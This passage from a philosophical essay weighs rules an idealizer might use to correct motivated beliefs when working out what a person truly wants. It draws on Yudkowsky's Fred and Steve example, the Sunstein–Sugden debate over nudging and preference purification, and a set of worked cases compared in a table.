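Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Each Impact term is how much *o* changes the expected value of some other outcome *x*ᵢ, according to the person's beliefs.

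Suppose the smoker values the pleasure of smoking at 2, serious illness at −50 and good health at 0. If he thinks smoking raises his chance of illness by one percentage point, the Impact term is −0.5 and smoking is worth 1.5 to him, so he smokes. If the true figure is 20 points and the idealizer corrects his belief, the Impact term becomes −10 and smoking is worth −8 to him. The idealizer has changed only a probability. The smoker enjoys cigarettes as much as before, but no longer thinks they are worth it.

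When a belief is motivated, the probability a person assigns to an outcome depends partly on what he values. If the smoker enjoyed cigarettes less, he would estimate a higher risk. An idealizer could therefore change his choice either by replacing his risk estimate or by reducing his enjoyment and letting him revise the estimate himself. Only the first method is a correction of fact.

In the Fred and Steve example that inspired the criterion, Yudkowsky corrects a motive without settling the relevant fact. He extrapolates a Fred who has less hatred and repudiates the murder, but he never says whether Steve hurts people.

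If Steve does hurt people, Fred's belief is true and the idealizer has nothing to correct in it. A calmer Fred might still want someone to stop Steve, perhaps by having him arrested. The change in what Fred wants comes entirely from losing his hatred.

If Steve is harmless, the idealizer could tell Fred so and leave his hatred unchanged. Fred might then give up his plan to kill Steve, because he thinks hatred is never a reason to kill and he has lost the only other reason he offered. But his hatred could easily lead him to a new one, such as that Steve is bound to hurt someone eventually. If the idealizer corrected that belief too, Fred might still kill Steve because he thinks Steve deserves to die, and facts about Steve's conduct might not change that belief.

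Yudkowsky would probably not see this as a problem. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred as much like his regret after learning that the diamond was in box B. But the diamond is in box B whatever Fred feels, so he will agree that he chose the wrong box as long as he wants the diamond. Whether he regrets wanting to kill Steve depends on how much he still hates him.

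The endorsement criterion is more restrained than Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred because the idealizer replaces only the belief and leaves the motive alone. If the mother disavows her love's influence on what she thinks about the theft, the idealizer works out what she would want if she knew the truth and still loved her son as much as ever.

Correcting a mother's belief about her son does stop her love from influencing that belief. A similar change seems harmless when the motive is enjoyment of cigarettes, since nobody would say that underestimating the risk of cancer is part of enjoying a cigarette. But if loving someone partly consists in thinking well of them, a mother who judges her son as a stranger would has lost some of her love. The claim that the correction targets only the belief, and not the motive, is therefore more convincing for some motives than for others.

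### "As judged by themselves"

The claim about authority is harder to assess, but a dispute in behavioural economics has tested a similar one. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed arranging options to steer people towards better choices without removing any option. In their best-known example, a cafeteria director puts fruit where customers will see it before the cake. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that they aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

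Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that Thaler and Sunstein use the phrase "as judged by themselves" in two ways. Sometimes it refers to a judgment that people actually hold. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him immediately. At other times it refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden's example is Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks he is eating sensibly until he has a heart attack. Anyone who says that Bill wanted a nudge before then is describing what he would have wanted if he had been better informed.

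Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein have no independent way to identify errors in the imaginary cases. They take it as obvious that obesity is bad for people and infer that obese people must be reasoning badly. An idealizer could similarly argue that the mother's decision is so bad for her that she must secretly disapprove of the love that motivated it.

The endorsement criterion combines both meanings. Its verdict is hypothetical, like the better-informed Bill's, but it is supposed to express an attitude the person already has, like the guests' gratitude. Whether it does varies from person to person. Fred already thinks that hatred is no reason to kill, but Sugden's example of Jane is less clear.

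Sugden imagines a questionnaire that asks Jane, who is overweight, why she usually chooses the cake although she knows what dieticians advise. Only one of its eight answers describes a failure of self-control. Two others are that expert advice is always changing and that she puts on weight whatever she eats. Sugden suggests that the first of these may be a way of fitting her beliefs to her preferences and the second may be self-deception, so both could be motivated beliefs. He guesses that most people would choose answers like these, which treat the experts' advice as mistaken. If the idealizer corrected only what Jane now calls an error, it would leave these beliefs in place. If it first told her about her motives, she might disavow them, but she would then be answering under conditions the idealizer chose.

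In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, a comment on Sugden's paper, Sunstein (2017) replied that the phrase "as judged by themselves" was never meant to rebut the charge of paternalism. He and Thaler accept a mild paternalism, and the phrase limits what it may do. He compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would, to a destination the driver chooses. Many nudges fit this description. For example, Luke, a heart patient who sometimes forgets his medication, is glad when his doctor texts him about it.

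The comparison works for Fred's diamond too. It works less well when the destination affects the driver's beliefs about the route. Suppose a driver's love of the sea leads him to believe that the coast road is the quickest way home. The device can correct his belief about the time, but it can't determine whether he wanted a quick journey or an excuse to see the sea.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about how many people see themselves as needing help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed. Sugden (2017), in his reply, also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objected that almost anyone could agree to such a broad question. The question also began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He thought it would be better to count how many people use devices that restrain them, such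 as a button that lets gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Neither figure measures how many people would disavow a motive behind a belief, since a gambler can admit to weak self-control and still believe in his lucky numbers.

The most difficult case for Sunstein is his own example of Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor can recommend it or advise against it, emphasising what he could lose by choosing otherwise, and he will follow her advice and be equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that the doctor can't work out which advice to give from Thomas's own judgment alone, and that she needs some direct inquiry into his welfare. Thomas's judgment still rules out any outcome that he would dislike.

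Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. On the way to the operating theatre, Thomas might look at a website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that because Thomas's judgment depends on the context, it can't determine the context in which he should judge.

The same applies to the mother if she disavows her love's influence after an hour of calm thought but endorses it in the visiting room. The idealizer can't use her verdict to decide where to ask her. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* compares approaches in the field and finds that they differ mainly in which of two principles they rely on. One principle requires that what counts as good for a person should not vary with context, and the other gives the person's own judgment final authority. The idealizer would like to follow both, but it has to choose between them because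 the mother's judgment varies with context.

The person's own values therefore determine the verdict only to the extent that the reflection condition doesn't favor one verdict over another. Fred makes the decision himself if he disavows his hatred in every reasonable setting, but if the mother's answer changes with the setting, the idealizer makes the decision by choosing a setting. Her answers may still limit the idealizer, as Thomas's judgment may, because it can refrain from any correction that she would reject in every setting.

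### Purifying preferences and correcting beliefs

Economists call the general method behind this dispute preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method relies on a model of a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the shell causes the errors, and the agent inside has consistent preferences that the economist can recover.

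They question this picture with a thought experiment. Joe chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Removing Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference for either cake or fruit.

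*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. A defender of the endorsement criterion could argue similarly. Fred's plan conflicts with his own view that hatred is no reason to kill, whether or not he has a peaceful inner self. But consistency alone doesn't determine which attitude he should give up, since he could also resolve the conflict by deciding that hatred is a good reason to kill.

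Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Energy companies often sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs sometimes pay more than they need to. Economists can call this a mistake because they can rank the offers by price, whatever the customer thinks, whereas no similar ranking exists for cake and fruit.

Most factual beliefs are more like energy tariffs than like cake and fruit. Whether Steve hurts people does not depend on Fred's opinion. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Kőszegi and Rabin that uses this kind of standard. Kőszegi and Rabin infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose, compare those beliefs with how often the events happen, and work out what the people would have chosen if their beliefs had been correct. The method does not use people's opinions of the motives behind their beliefs.

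Economists need people's own judgment because no fact settles whether cake is better than fruit. A fact usually does settle whether a belief is true, but under the endorsement criterion the idealizer still consults the person's judgment. The criterion therefore brings the difficulties of purifying preferences into the correction of beliefs, where most of them are avoidable.

Even so, an idealizer must be careful about which beliefs it attributes to people. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. When some of them also make certain other choices, an economist can describe them as if they misjudged the odds, even though they have just read the odds and would repeat them correctly if asked. Similarly, the mother may act as if she thought her son innocent when she only wants him to have the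 best lawyer.

### Five rules and five cases

An idealizer could follow at least four other rules. It could correct every false belief, whatever sustains it. It could remove the motive's influence from every motivated belief, so that the person believes what their own evidence supports. It could remove that influence only where the person disavows it. Or it could tell the actual person which belief it thinks is false, and correct it only with their permission.

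Two new cases, along with those of Fred, the mother and the shopkeeper, help to compare these rules. In the first, a husband believes, out of jealousy, that his wife is having an affair, and he asks a solicitor to start divorce proceedings. His only evidence is two late evenings and a new coat. He is ashamed of his jealousy and thinks it should never influence what he believes about her. She is in fact having an affair.

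In the other case, a factory owner believes, out of loyalty to her workers, that the factory's waste is harmless to the village downstream. Laboratory tests clearly show that she is wrong. She asks her lawyer to oppose a rule against the discharge because the rule would force the factory to close. She approves of her loyalty influencing this belief, since she thinks a good owner doesn't put a laboratory report before her workers' jobs.

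The table shows what happens to each belief when the idealizer works out what the person wants. In every case except the husband's, the person's own evidence points to the truth.

| Case | Endorsement criterion | Correct every false belief | Correct every motivated belief | Remove only disavowed influence | Ask permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred: false belief, disavows hatred | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Probably kept |
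| Husband: true belief, disavows jealousy | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Factory owner: false belief, endorses loyalty | Kept | Corrected | Corrected | Kept | Probably kept |
| Mother: false belief, endorses love's influence | Kept | Corrected | Corrected | Kept | Probably kept |
| Shopkeeper: false belief, no view of pride | Kept | Corrected | Corrected | Kept | Probably corrected |

Fred loses his false belief under every rule except permission. If the idealizer asked the present Fred, Fred would probably insist that Steve was dangerous.

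The husband's case separates the rules that aim at truth from those that aim at good reasoning. Without his jealousy, two late evenings and a coat would not convince him of the affair. An idealizer that removed the jealousy would conclude that he wants to stay married, although he would want a divorce if he knew about the affair. This is a poor result if the idealizer knows about the affair.

But his solicitor probably knows no more about the affair than he does, so she can't follow a rule that depends on whether his belief is true. She can ask what he would want if he judged the evidence as he thinks he should, and he may then want to talk to his wife before filing for divorce. Removing only the disavowed influence is a sensible rule for an adviser who has to act without knowing the truth. Under this rule, the husband's own view of jealousy also counts whether or not he is right about the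 affair, whereas under the endorsement criterion it counts only if he is wrong.

The solicitor would still find it hard to remove one influence and keep everything else. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, a paper in the same dispute, argues that people's responses to context are an integral part of how they decide, so it seems incoherent to look for their true preferences by taking those responses away. Jealousy may likewise have determined what the husband noticed. Without it he might never have registered the coat, and the solicitor would have to decide whether to let him keep that evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more extreme version of the problem for AI systems that learn from behaviour. Without further assumptions, such a system can't rule out that people are acting to satisfy their preferences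 as little as possible.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim that would suit the solicitor. They accept that a professional who must act for a client may turn the client's inconsistent preferences into a usable model, as long as she doesn't claim to have found preferences hidden in the client all along. The solicitor could call her account of the husband without jealousy a working model, and leave open whether it describes the real him.

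The factory owner's case shows what can go wrong when someone endorses a decent motive. The endorsement criterion requires her lawyer to leave her belief about the waste uncorrected and conclude that she wants the discharge to continue. But she might be horrified to learn that the discharge was making children ill, in which case the lawyer, out of respect for her loyalty, has attributed to her a wish she would find appalling. The villagers also never agreed that her loyalty should affect what anyone believes about their water.

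One could add an exception for beliefs that harm other people, but it would be hard to limit. The mother's belief also affects others, because her husband and her other children depend on the family's savings. None of the five rules distinguishes her from the factory owner, since none depends on who is harmed. An idealizer that had to decide which harms were serious enough to override an endorsement would again be relying on its own values. Correcting the factory owner's belief requires no such exception. Once she knew about the children, she might look for another way to save the jobs. If she still wanted to discharge the waste, her lawyer could refuse to help her, as anyone should refuse to help Ron.

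The two rules that require a disavowal leave the shopkeeper's forecast uncorrected, because he has no view about his pride and so hasn't disavowed it. Asking his permission works better because he only has to consider the forecast, not the motive behind it. If someone offers to go through the accounts with him, he has little reason to refuse.

Permission is also the rule closest to Sugden's own position. He and his coauthors suggest treating citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. Yudkowsky recommends similar deference for human helpers but rejects it for a powerful genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing someone this way and shooting him. The right amount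 of deference may therefore depend on how reliable and powerful the helper is, which is a separate question from what Fred wants.

Of the five, only the rule to correct every false belief permits correcting a fact regardless of the person's motives or consent. The mother's case is the strongest objection to this rule, because she values her faith in her son and does not want to lose it. But the idealizer can correct a model of her without telling the real woman anything, and it can count her wish to keep her faith among the things she wants. A mother who knew that her son was guilty might say, "Defend him, but keep half the savings for his sister, and don't tell me what you know." This answer respects her faith without assuming that he is innocent. Some informed mothers might no longer see the point of such faith, and the idealizer would then have to decide how much weight to give the uninformed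 mother's wish.

The rule also does nothing about Fred's hatred, which may remain even after all his factual errors are corrected. Motives need a second rule, and Yudkowsky's formula already contains one in the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". An idealizer that kept this clause apart from "knew more" would first tell Fred the truth about Steve, whatever Fred thought of his hatred, and then ask whether he wanted the hatred to count. The facts would come first because people's verdicts on their motives often depend on the facts, as Nora's did.

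This arrangement still needs a reflection condition for the verdict on hatred. It also works only where the idealizer knows which beliefs are false. For the two parents who disagree about puberty blockers, it would have to rely on the available evidence and on someone's view of how much evidence is enough.
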